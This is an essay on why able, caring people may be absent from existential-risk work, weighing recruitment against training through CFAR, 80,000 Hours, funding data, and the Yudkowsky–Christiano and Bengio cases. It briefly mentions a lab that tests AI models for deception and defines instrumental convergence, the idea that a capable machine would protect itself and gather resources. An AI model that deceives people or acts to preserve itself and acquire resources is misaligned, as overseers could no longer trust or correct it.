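# Why skilled, caring people may not be working on existential risk, and whether to recruit or train them

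## The question and where it came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Some philosophers, researchers and donors think that lowering these risks matters more than nearly anything else a person could do with a career, and they have long wondered why so few others work on them. Many people are capable and many are kind, including some who give up a good deal of money and comfort to help strangers, but very few people who are both work on existential risk. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that has run workshops on thinking skills since 2012 (with a break after 2020), treats this partly as a question about human minds, and asks what blind spots lead even unusually moral and capable people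 to overlook enormous problems. Other people give different answers. Which answer is right affects whether to spend money on finding people or on teaching them.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts his wording. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild. Whether a nuclear war would meet it depends on how many people survived the aftermath and how much they could recover. Ord uses a separate term, existential risk factor, for anything that raises the odds of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, such as a conventional war that pushed states into building deadlier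 weapons.

The argument for putting these risks first is mostly arithmetic. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, pointed out that on many theories of value even a small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive. Lowering the chance that they all die by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 of them in expectation, and the number is vastly larger if future people count too. Many critics reject the argument or the probabilities used in it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for instance, treats existential risk from AI as speculation and puts job losses, bias and concentrated computing power first.

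Nearly everything written about recruiting for existential risk concerns AI, partly because many people who worry about existential risk think AI is the largest part of it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at one in ten over the coming century. Another reason is that some of the writing comes from groups with ties to AI safety, such as CFAR. Anna Salamon, who helped to found CFAR, recalls in *What’s going on at CFAR?* (2025) that from 2012 to 2020 most of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR found staff for AI safety organisations or because they expected it to help in other ways. *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) made the link official and listed machine-learning students and researchers first among the people CFAR wanted to reach.

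In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the careers charity 80,000 Hours also announced that its proactive effort would go to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term* adds that the charity would have to stop writing new material on other subjects, though it counts topics such as the effect of AI on biosecurity as part of AI safety. The evidence therefore leans towards AI safety. It may not apply to work on pandemics or nuclear weapons, which people can enter through older professions, such as epidemiology and diplomacy, that have their own degrees and career ladders.

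### Three traits

*Why CFAR?*, a fundraising post from December 2013, contains the description of skilled, caring people that most shaped the debate over why they may be absent from work on existential risk. It names three properties that CFAR hoped to build into a community.

Competence is the ability to get things done in the world, which includes working hard, following through on plans, organising a team, and starting a business and keeping it running. Epistemic rationality is the ability to form fairly accurate beliefs. It matters most where data are scarce, where conventional wisdom is wrong, or where motivated cognition (reasoning towards the conclusion one would like) is tempting. CFAR called the remaining trait "do-gooding", and Salamon later called it caring. It means wanting the world to be better for all its people strongly enough to start or join projects that might help, while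 looking for those that might help a lot.

Someone can be competent and caring but lack epistemic rationality, at least on a particular subject. For example, a woman who runs a food bank has persuaded a supermarket chain to donate, keeps thirty volunteers turning up in February, and has not had a proper holiday in four years. Then a volunteer shows her a map on which the hungriest families live across the river, with no bus to the food bank. She finds a reason to distrust the map, because moving would mean admitting that she chose the wrong site.

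She may still find out, because sooner or later someone will count the families who come. A person working on existential risk gets much less such feedback. Nobody can observe an extinction that didn't happen, so a mistaken plan can look fine for a whole career. This is why people in the field put so much weight on a trait that most employers would rank below reliability.

The three overlap. CFAR's definition of do-gooding includes taking the initiative, which is a good part of competence, and looking for the projects that help most, which requires accurate beliefs. Someone who lies awake worrying about the fate of humanity but never does anything about it would score poorly on CFAR's version of caring, although most people would say she cares a great deal. Two writers who disagree about whether caring is the scarce ingredient may be using the word differently, one for the feeling alone and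 the other to include initiative and the search for the most helpful projects.

### Recruiting and two kinds of training

Recruiting means finding people who already have the necessary skills and getting them to work on existential risk. For example, an adviser might persuade a machine-learning graduate to apply to a safety team instead of an advertising company.

People often confuse two kinds of training. General training teaches thinking skill, competence or caring, whatever the student goes on to do with it. At a CFAR workshop, for example, a start-up founder and a mathematician might practise the same techniques for examining a disagreement. Field training teaches newcomers the knowledge and craft of one field. In AI safety, it is now mostly done through research fellowships, which give newcomers a mentor and a project. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) forecasts that 2,000 to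 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. Evidence that field training works is not evidence that general training does. A physicist can clearly learn to run experiments on language models, but it is much less certain that anyone can teach her good judgement.

Real programmes mix recruiting and training. Salamon remembers workshop guests who went on to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, or to help found another one. The workshop may have taught them to think better, or it may have mainly recruited them by introducing them to their future colleagues. It is also hard to tell how much fellowships teach, because many accept fewer than 3% of applicants and would turn out impressive people even if they taught them nothing.

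### The field from 2008 to 2015

Salamon joined in 2008. She recalls that "maybe five full-time equivalents" were then working on existential risk from AI, spread over about twenty people. The numbers are rough and she wrote them down some seventeen years later, but nobody who was around then seems to remember the field being large. She also remembers feeling isolated from almost everyone else, because the risk "somehow couldn't register" with them.

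Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, decided that arguments about existential risk needed reputable people behind them, because many listeners judge an argument by who is making it. He lent his own name to the cause in talks around the world, which he describes as fairly difficult. He did convince the philosopher Huw Price, whom he met in a shared taxi in Copenhagen. According to Price's *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), plans for the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of conversations among Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees in the spring of 2012. Three years later the centre won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project on extreme technological risk, part of which dealt with reputation in science.

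Funding grew quickly after that. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than fifty organisations had some kind of programme. The field looks small partly because these totals cover only groups that explicitly worked on the risk from superintelligent machines. They leave out computer scientists who worked on verifying or controlling software for other reasons, some of whom may have helped unintentionally.

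Headcounts for 2015 are less reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, and its model implied about 50 technical researchers in 2015. A commenter who had been around in 2015 said he would have guessed 30 at most. The author agreed that 50 was too high, because the model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since its founding. For example, it counts thirty safety researchers at Google DeepMind as early as 2010.

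By late 2015, a field of a few dozen people had rich backers, and the shortage seemed to have moved from money to people. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) described a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash. One can measure this roughly by asking people who lead the work how much funding they would trade for a good worker. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for one especially good researcher, the lowest answer was around £100,000 and two were in the millions.

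AI safety looked like a clear case of a talent gap. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Open Philanthropy Project had added $1 million (its estimate of what the remaining good proposals needed), and FHI and CSER had large academic grants but might not be able to fill their positions. A post by 80,000 Hours argued that higher salaries would not help much, because the skills take many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research. The same post also mentions funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem. 80,000 Hours later admitted that talk of "talent gaps" had confused people, since what a field lacks is always some specific skill.

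Andrew Critch's *The 2015 x-risk ecosystem* (2015) assesses eight organisations one at a time ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Critch had left a job in algorithmic stock trading that year and spent seven weeks travelling between Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley to meet their staff, because he wanted to know where to give his money and where to work.

| Group | Main work | Money, according to Critch | What it was short of |
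|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | Research | Grants of 5–10 million that year | Staff |
| CSER, Cambridge | Research | Grants of 5–10 million that year | Staff |
| FLI | Promoting research | Grants of 5–10 million that year | Staff |
| MIRI | Technical research | Budget of about 1.5 million | Funds |
| CFAR | Training and recruiting | Budget of about 0.5 million | Funds |
| Global Priorities Project, Oxford | Policy | Had not reached its funding goal | Funds |
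| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | Had reached its funding goal | Neither, for the moment |
| Strategic Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy, Oxford | Policy | Ample grants | More researchers elsewhere to consult |

From this, Critch reasoned that the best use of a donated dollar was CFAR, which planned to recruit and train people for the groups that had money and no one to spend it on, followed by MIRI. He had a stake in both groups. *Center for Applied Rationality*, on the EA Forum, lists him as one of CFAR's four founders, and he had just chosen to work at MIRI. He acknowledged that he knew these two groups best, had influenced both, and could easily be wrong in ranking them against the others. His figure for CFAR may also be low, since AI Impacts puts CFAR's 2015 spending at $920,000.

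The spending figures do support Critch's main point, though. Three groups with grants of 5 to 10 million each had received at least 15 million between them (Critch gives no currency, but presumably he means dollars), in a year when the whole field spent about 3.3 million on AI safety. Part of the gap arises because grants run for several years, universities release money slowly, and FHI and CSER also studied other dangers. Some of the money may also be counted twice, because FLI passed grants on to others. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that a lack of money held the three institutes back.

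Even in 2015, not every organisation in this small field was short of people. MIRI had more researchers willing and ready to join than it could pay. Critch partly credits CFAR's recruiting and training programmes, and if he is right, a little organised effort could turn a shortage of people into a surplus. But MIRI also wanted an unusual sort of mathematician and didn't have to follow a university's rules, so its experience may be a poor guide to whom FHI or CSER could have hired.

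An empty post also does not explain itself. It stays empty if nobody alive could do the job, and equally if a hundred people could and none of them has heard of it. On 2 January 2016 Salamon, in *Why CFAR's Mission?* (2016), came down on the side of there being too few such people. Hers is one of five explanations now in circulation. They can all be true at once of different people, but each calls for a different policy:

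- Too few people yet have enough epistemic rationality, competence and caring together, so someone has to train more of them.
- Such people exist, but nobody has reached them or made them a convincing case, so the field should recruit.
- They know about the risks and care more about other things, often people closer to them in place or time, so the task is to widen their concern, if anyone knows how.
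- They have considered the work and have good reasons to stay away, so the field should answer those reasons or change its plans, and otherwise leave them to what they are doing.
- They want to come and cannot get in, so the field needs posts, mentors and better hiring more than it needs another wave of applicants.

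## The view that too few such people exist yet

In her 2016 post, Salamon answers questions from an imaginary sceptic. One question is why CFAR trains people when it could look for those who already have the skills. Salamon answers that there don't seem to be enough of them yet, and that training does seem to produce more. She makes the first claim without having counted such people. A later section, "Can clear thinking and concern be taught?", discusses whether training works.

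### From absence to scarcity

On Salamon's account, someone with enormous amounts of epistemic rationality, competence and caring would already be working on the world's biggest problems without having been recruited. Her rationality and competence would let her find a way to affect those problems, and her caring would compel her to take it. The same holds for everyone above some combined level of the three traits (the threshold, for short). There can't be more such people than there are people now working effectively on these problems, and Salamon thinks few people are doing that work.

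The number of people working on existential risk is only an upper bound, because some of them may have got there with less ability and more luck. Salamon says she found the idea of existential risk partly by luck. For a while she drew the opposite conclusion from this. She couldn't picture thinkers with skills she lacked, so she assumed that anyone would need luck to hear about the subject, and that recruiters could supply that luck by telling people about it.

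She changed her mind because some people can reason their own way to the idea and then find new ways to act on it. She adds that even if nobody alive could do this, one can imagine a person who would, since much of what depends on luck at one level of skill depends on skill at a higher one. For example, one student learns about engineered pandemics because her flatmate left a magazine open on the kitchen table. Another, at nineteen, lists everything that might plausibly kill everybody and spends the summer reading about the four most likely, so she would have found the idea whoever she lived with.

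Such people do exist. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. He didn't reorganise his working life around the danger, which is understandable given the computers of the time. Salamon's argument depends on people both noticing a problem and finding something useful to do about it, and the second may be much harder.

Salamon uses an example about sweeping floors to explain why she puts so much weight on epistemic rationality. To sweep one floor, she would hire someone who is good at sweeping. For 250 floors, she would want an energetic, perceptive person who sticks to the task, notices whether it is going well and gets faster. Then she imagines 10<sup>25</sup> floors. Even if all eight billion people alive each swept a floor a minute without sleeping, they would need about 2.4 billion years. Skill at sweeping would not help, and Salamon doubts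 that general competence would either. Any solution would probably be a very strange method built on basic science or politics, and whoever found it would have to get through many wrong guesses without getting attached to one of them. She thinks existential risk from AI is a problem of this kind.

Ben Pace, a commenter, agreed that nobody could scale up ordinary sweeping, and asked how better rationality skills would help a person solve the largest version. He got no reply under the post. Another fair question is whether a huge problem has to be solved by one kind of person, since a problem with 10<sup>25</sup> floors may contain many problems with 250. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, needed a few clever ideas about whom to vaccinate and a very large number of health workers who turned up and kept good records.

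### How many would come without a push

The inference is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that N people above the threshold are at work, and that a share p of all the people above it arrive without anyone recruiting them. If recruiters have brought in nobody so far, the number of people above the threshold is

N / p.

Take N = 1,000. If p is 1, exactly 1,000 such people exist and recruiters have nobody left to find. If p is 0.5, there are 2,000, and recruiters could double the workforce. If p is 0.05, there are 20,000, and 19,000 of them are doing something else. (If recruiters did bring in some of the thousand, only the others belong in the numerator. With 400 recruits and p = 0.05, the total is 600 / 0.05, or 12,000.)

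So the conclusion depends almost entirely on p being close to 1. Without that assumption, the thousand people at work show only that at least a thousand exist. Salamon argues that p is likely to be high because capable people find paths and caring people take them, but she doesn't estimate it.

Surveying people in the field about how they got there would not be enough to estimate p. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 say they came unprompted. If p is 0.9, recruiters have already found the remaining hundred. If p is 0.05, 18,000 people are above the threshold, and recruiters have reached only 100 of the 17,100 who didn't come by themselves. The survey results would be the same in both cases. To estimate p, someone would have to pick out promising people before knowing what they would do. One could take 500 people who by 2010 had run something difficult, given away a good deal of money and made accurate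 forecasts, and check what they were working on in 2020.

The field's history gives a rough check. It grew from about five full-time equivalents in 2008, spread over some twenty people, to about 1,100 in 2025. The number of people with exceptional judgement, competence and concern can't have grown two-hundredfold in seventeen years, even allowing for those who were still at school in 2008. Either nearly all of the newcomers gained these qualities through training, which is hard to believe, or most of them are below Salamon's threshold, or p was far below 1 in 2008.

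The share isn't fixed, either. Someone who takes up the subject in 2026 has probably seen it in the news, which is itself a kind of prompt, so the early years better show who takes it up unprompted. If p was near 1 in those years, no more than about twenty people alive in 2008 were above the threshold and wanted to work on AI.

### "Really huge amounts"

Salamon might accept a number that small. Her claim is about people with "really huge amounts" of the three traits, but she doesn't say how much is huge. So whenever someone able and kind turns out to be working on something else, one can reply that she must not have had enough of at least one trait. If working on existential risk is part of what it means to be above the threshold, then p is 1 by definition, and the argument no longer bears on how many useful people a recruiter could find. Salamon's hypothetical thinkers push the argument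 in this direction. We can always imagine a person so capable that she would need no luck, but that doesn't give us a reason to think such a person is alive today.

On a more charitable reading, p rises with ability. For the few people at the very top it may be nearly 1, which makes the bound tight. Somewhat lower down it may be a tenth or a hundredth, which makes the bound too loose to matter much. But most of the people an organisation would be glad to hire are lower down, including excellent biosecurity researchers who would not have founded the field themselves.

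Huw Price, whom Tallinn persuaded in a Copenhagen taxi, is an awkward case for the argument. He went on to help start a research centre at Cambridge, so the conversation was worthwhile even if he was below the threshold. If he was above it, then at least one such person needed a prompt.

None of this contradicts Salamon's practical advice, which is milder than her argument. She wants the field to recruit competence, skill and caring wherever it can find them, and says only that this won't be enough and that people shouldn't stop there. The remaining dispute is over how to divide money and effort between recruiting and training. An upper bound on the number of exceptional people doesn't help much with that, since there could still be many or few very good but not exceptional people left to recruit.

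### How rare the combination is

A simpler argument also suggests that few such people exist. If the three traits are independent, meaning that people high in one are no more or less likely to be high in the others, then the share of people in the top 1% on all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Some of them are young children, some have retired and some have never had the chance to go to school, so perhaps a few thousand could do the work.

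The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If the top 5% on each trait is good enough, there are a million such people, and if only the top 0.1% will do, there are eight. Nobody knows which cut-off is right, so this arithmetic can't show that people are too scarce, though it does show how quickly requiring several traits at once shrinks the pool. It also supports training better than the upper bound does. At the 1% cut-off, about 2.4 million people have exactly two of the three traits, roughly 300 for every person who has all three. If someone could teach the missing trait to even a small fraction of them, that would add more people than a perfect search for those who already have all three.

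The traits are probably not independent. If competent people also tend to be rational, more people have both than if the traits were unrelated. Psychologists have studied a related pair, intelligence and rational thinking, but intelligence is a poor proxy for competence in Salamon's sense because many intelligent people are bad at practical tasks such as running a meeting.

Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto has argued for years that people can be intelligent without being rational. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, use "epistemic rationality" in much the same sense as CFAR. They report that scores on many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

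One of their problems concerns a virus that infects one person in a thousand. A test always detects it, but 5% of healthy people also test positive. If a random person tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%, because in a group of a thousand people, the one with the virus and about fifty without it will test positive.

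Intelligence seems to help even less with myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own opinion. Stanovich and West call the two virtually independent. In one of their experiments, some students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figures about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it.

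Later work has found a closer link on other tests. *The Rationality Quotient*, by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak, reports a correlation of 0.695 between its full battery of twenty rationality tests and a short set of verbal tests, so scores on one accounted for nearly half of the variation in the other. In a review of the book, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017) thought this result ruined the claim that intelligence tests miss rationality, though he agreed that it left some room for clever people to be foolish.

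In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people with a different set of tasks. Using a statistical method that tries to remove measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.54. More recently, Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh compared the scores of 1,570 twins. One of the tests was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few questions with tempting wrong answers, which Bates calls "a great little IQ test". He found that the ability behind vocabulary and number puzzles also explained scores on it (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*).

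The table below shows how much these figures matter, assuming that two of the traits follow a bell curve and have the correlation in the first column, and that the third is independent of both.

| Correlation between two traits | Where the figure comes from | In the top 1% on all three, per million | Out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent traits | 1 | 8,000 |
| 0.30 | Within the range in Stanovich and West | about 6 | about 45,000 |
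| 0.54 | Burgoyne and colleagues | about 15 | about 120,000 |
| 0.695 | The battery that Ritchie discussed | about 26 | about 210,000 |

The lower rows are probably too generous for this subject. The Cognitive Reflection Test and the tasks in Burgoyne's study are puzzles with right answers, and people lose nothing by getting them right. Work on existential risk more often requires people to notice that a project they have spent years on was a mistake. That is much closer to avoiding myside bias, which neither Burgoyne nor Bates tested. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, found myside bias just as hard to predict from questionnaires. People who describe themselves as willing to consider contrary evidence do better on most reasoning tasks, often even after allowing for intelligence, but they are no better at avoiding myside bias. So it would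 be unwise for a field to assume that the people it hires for their excellent degrees will also have this trait.

But even the number in the first row is several times the size of the AI safety field in 2025, and some people in that field would not be in the top 1% on any measure. The difference could mean that the real threshold is higher. It could also mean that many of these people are working on malaria or climate change, which fits Salamon's argument, since it covers whichever problems are most important. Or they may not be working on any of these problems.

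### Luck and persuasion

Zoltan Berrigomo, commenting under Salamon's post, doubted that having the traits is enough to have an effect. He thought that changing the world is extremely hard and also takes luck, and when pressed he said it takes a lot of luck. Salamon had in mind the luck that helps a person find the problem, while Berrigomo meant the luck needed to make progress on it. Suppose that a thousand people above the threshold all find the problem and work on it, but nine in ten have bad luck. An observer who counts the people working effectively will find a hundred, and will wrongly conclude that at most a hundred people are above the threshold.

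The commenter ChristianKl replied that if luck matters, it is even more important to have many people with the three traits, because some of them will get lucky. That is sensible, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the upper bound, and it supports recruiting people as much as training them.

Berrigomo also thought that impact requires persuading people who aren't thinking rationally and respond to overconfidence, salesmanship and emotional appeals. Someone who has spent years learning to distrust these methods may be bad at using them. As a counterexample, ChristianKl described a community camp in Berlin where he found a CFAR instructor named Valentine the most charismatic person present, even though Valentine kept telling people that he might be wrong. But people at such a camp already enjoy that sort of talk, and it might not appeal to a parliamentary committee. Another commenter, AlexZ, thought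 that people who study rationality together pick up odd vocabulary and unusual beliefs, and find it hard to imagine how an argument sounds to someone who has neither.

If persuasion is a fourth requirement, suitable people are rarer still. Requiring the top 10% of persuaders would cut the 8,000 to 800, if the skill is independent of the rest. That supports Salamon's view that there are too few. It gives less support to her remedy, because a workshop on clear thinking might not make anybody more persuasive, and on Berrigomo's view it could make them less persuasive. A field can also avoid the problem by dividing the labour, as Tallinn did when he used his reputation to support other people's research.

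A commenter called elharo, by contrast, accepted Salamon's inference but thought the missing trait was caring (see the section on concern for distant and future people).

### Yudkowsky's harsher version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whose essays and conversation Salamon credits with improving her thinking, has gone much further than she did. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he lists 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end, he says that he worked out the dangers "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody prompted him. He finds it hard to hope for real work on alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) from people who waited for someone else to give them a persuasive argument.

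He is just as doubtful about bringing in geniuses from other fields, and says you can't pay them $5 million each and expect great work. Many of them made their names in subjects where it is quickly obvious whether a result is good, and they may not do as well where it isn't. Their choice of those subjects also suggests to him that they went where their talent would show instead of where it was most needed. He thinks neither they nor the people funding them could tell good alignment work from bad. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties, have a better chance than a random person. He would have slightly more hope in promising large rewards for good work, to be paid once someone has done it.

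Salamon sees not turning up as evidence that a person is below a very high threshold, but thinks someone below it may still be well worth recruiting. Yudkowsky thinks needing a prompt is evidence that a person lacks the ability that matters most. His test for a core alignment researcher is whether the person could have written his list from scratch without being asked. Reading it and agreeing with it doesn't count. Since no one else had written it, he concluded that humanity still had only one person who could, which makes N and p both 1 in the terms used above.

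He and Salamon also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky calls the ability to notice such dangers unaided "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he doesn't know how to train into others, and says that he tried very hard to replace himself. If he is right, the shortage is real, but CFAR can't yet remedy it by training people, because training helps only if the ability can be taught.

His own history only partly fits the test. In autobiographical essays, he describes an earlier period when he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and assumed it would be good. He eventually found the flaw, but a recruiter who met him in those years would have had to reject him or wait for him to find it.

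Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejected the test in a reply published the same month, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching and collects points people had already made. Other researchers had no particular reason to write such a list, so their not having done so is weak evidence about whether they could. He adds that people were already making more careful arguments elsewhere, citing a report from his own centre. By his account, it describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and only about half of them overlap. Christiano is not a neutral judge of that report's quality, but readers can check the overlap by comparing the two documents.

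He also doubts that Yudkowsky knows much about how research succeeds. In his view society has put very little effort into alignment so far, and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. MIRI's lack of progress is then a poor guide to what a large number of capable outsiders could do. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments before AI becomes dangerous, and the more feedback there is, the less it matters that a physicist made her name in a subject that had plenty. (How well experts do after changing fields is a question for a later section.)

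The two men do agree on a good deal. Christiano thinks that relatively few researchers are effectively focused on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk. He also thinks that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, because companies can build useful products without solving alignment, so practical necessity won't make them solve it in time. This is close to Salamon's reason for valuing epistemic rationality. It supports her view that the trait is important and in short supply, but not the idea that people who have it always turn up without help.

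A commenter under Christiano's reply thought it "insane" to expect no progress from anyone who hadn't found the problem for themselves, and could think of no other field like that. Nobody expects climate scientists to have discovered global warming independently before starting a doctorate. Yudkowsky could answer that climate scientists have measurements to check their ideas against, and that a young field without them needs people who can work out for themselves what to do. This is plausible for the first few people in a field, but it is a strange requirement for those who join much later and can read what the others wrote.

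The same commenter mentioned that when Yudkowsky's list came out, he had written his own list of disagreements with it and kept it private. Until he mentioned it, nobody could have distinguished him from someone who had nothing to say. When Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't shared it, he said that turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, and that he expected somebody better known to do it better. He was also a graduate student in mathematics trying to move into the field, and he didn't want to seem like an arrogant newcomer.

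## The view that they exist but have not been reached or convinced

Recruiters think able, caring people are missing from the field because almost everyone chooses a career from the things their friends, teachers and first employers happen to talk about, rather than from a full list of the world's problems. A woman with all three of Salamon's traits may spend thirty years improving water pumps because her tutor worked on them. If most careers go like this, the unprompted share p is low, and by the N / p calculation in the previous section, many thousands of suitable people are still to be found.

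On this view, recruiting also achieves a lot for the effort it takes. Asya Bergal funds such work at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she argues that a researcher nearly doubles her impact by spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds that the best people get considerably more done than their colleagues, so finding one can be worth a good deal of effort.

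### How people came in

In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each listed the four things that had most influenced their career, without being shown any options. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% an effective altruism conference and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

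These figures probably overstate how much recruiters contributed. The team found some of its respondents through organisations that recruit, and people answering a funder's questions may think first of what the funder paid for, as Bergal acknowledges. Open Philanthropy had run a similar survey of about 200 people in 2020, by invitation only, and most of those invited were people it or its advisers knew. The answers can't establish how large p is, because they come from people who have already entered the field.

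The stories Bergal collected are more informative, though she picked them. Max Nadeau decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on it. At university he met people who were, and in 2022 he went to a small workshop in California, which he calls "extremely random". Another guest offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning course. He had planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2015, during his first week at university. Eight years later he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

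Nadeau's case only partly fits Salamon's view. He noticed the problem by himself, as she would expect of someone with a lot of epistemic rationality, but he needed chance meetings to find something to do about it. Other people in Bergal's post describe a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer thinks friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Julian Hazell says he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. If most recruits are like Brewer and Hazell, recruiters gain months of work from each person instead of a whole career, and p is higher than the survey suggests.

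Bergal says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. Her survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when students without friends to introduce them to the subject could easily have missed it.

### How many able people are outside

Effective altruism overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, a loose group of people interested in clear thinking and, often, in AI. By a generous count that includes people who come and go, the two together have about 20,000 members, or one in every 400,000 people worldwide.

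If the community's average IQ is 128, as its members' survey answers imply, about 9,000 of them would have an IQ above 130. About 27 million people in the developed world do, or roughly 3,000 outside the community for every one in it. The community is a small minority even in the professions it draws on most. More than half of the people who answered a 2023 survey of rationalists worked with computers. Scaling that up to the whole community gives around 5,650 American software engineers, out of 4.4 million. The same method gives about 170 American lawyers, out of 1.3 million.

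This shows that the field has not already used up the world's clever people, but Salamon never claimed that it had, and a high IQ does not guarantee any of her three traits. People outside these communities may also be doing important work already. By one estimate, all the effective altruist organisations together employed about 650 people in 2021. The Gates Foundation alone has had about 1,800 staff, many of whom presumably think they are doing good as effectively as they can.

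Suppose that 300 able people read the case for working on existential risk, and ten join while 290 are unmoved. The ten will agree with one another and seldom hear from the 290, whom they may easily mistake for people who never read it. A field in this position will tend to think that too few people have heard its argument, when the argument may be unconvincing, or sound but not yet backed by evidence.

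### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is an unusually well-documented case of an able person who came late to existential risk. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2023 he publicly changed his mind about existential risk and then wrote about how that happened.

Bengio had known about the subject for years. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him. *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015), a blog post, lists all three among the signatories and describes the letter as neither alarmist nor reactionary, so a person could sign it without being very worried. Less than four weeks after Salamon's post, MIT Technology Review published an interview with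 Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016). The magazine's introduction said that people who fear dangerously intelligent machines misunderstand the state of computer science. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* quotes him complaining in the interview about people who were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made".

A doctoral student in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory commented under *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* that the two of them had discussed AI risk several times and that Bengio's view had shifted. In 2019 Bengio moderated a public argument, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a capable machine will tend to protect itself and gather resources whatever its final goal is, because these help with almost any goal. Bengio also read *Human Compatible*,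 by Stuart Russell, one of the debaters, before it was published that year. A recruiter could probably have done little more to expose him to the arguments.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio explained why none of this had changed what he worked on. He understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous, and he doubted that anyone could design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind. Most of his colleagues thought the same. He was pleased that some people studied AI safety, but he kept trying to give neural networks the ability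 to reason deliberately.

In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio answers, "I used to think exactly like this".

But he thinks he was wrong about more than dates. He describes himself as "looking the other way", and says people reach for reassuring arguments because it hurts to consider that their life's work might do great harm. This is motivated cognition, one of the failings that CFAR hoped to train people out of. However, he wrote this account after changing his mind, and people who have just changed their minds may be too hard on their earlier selves.

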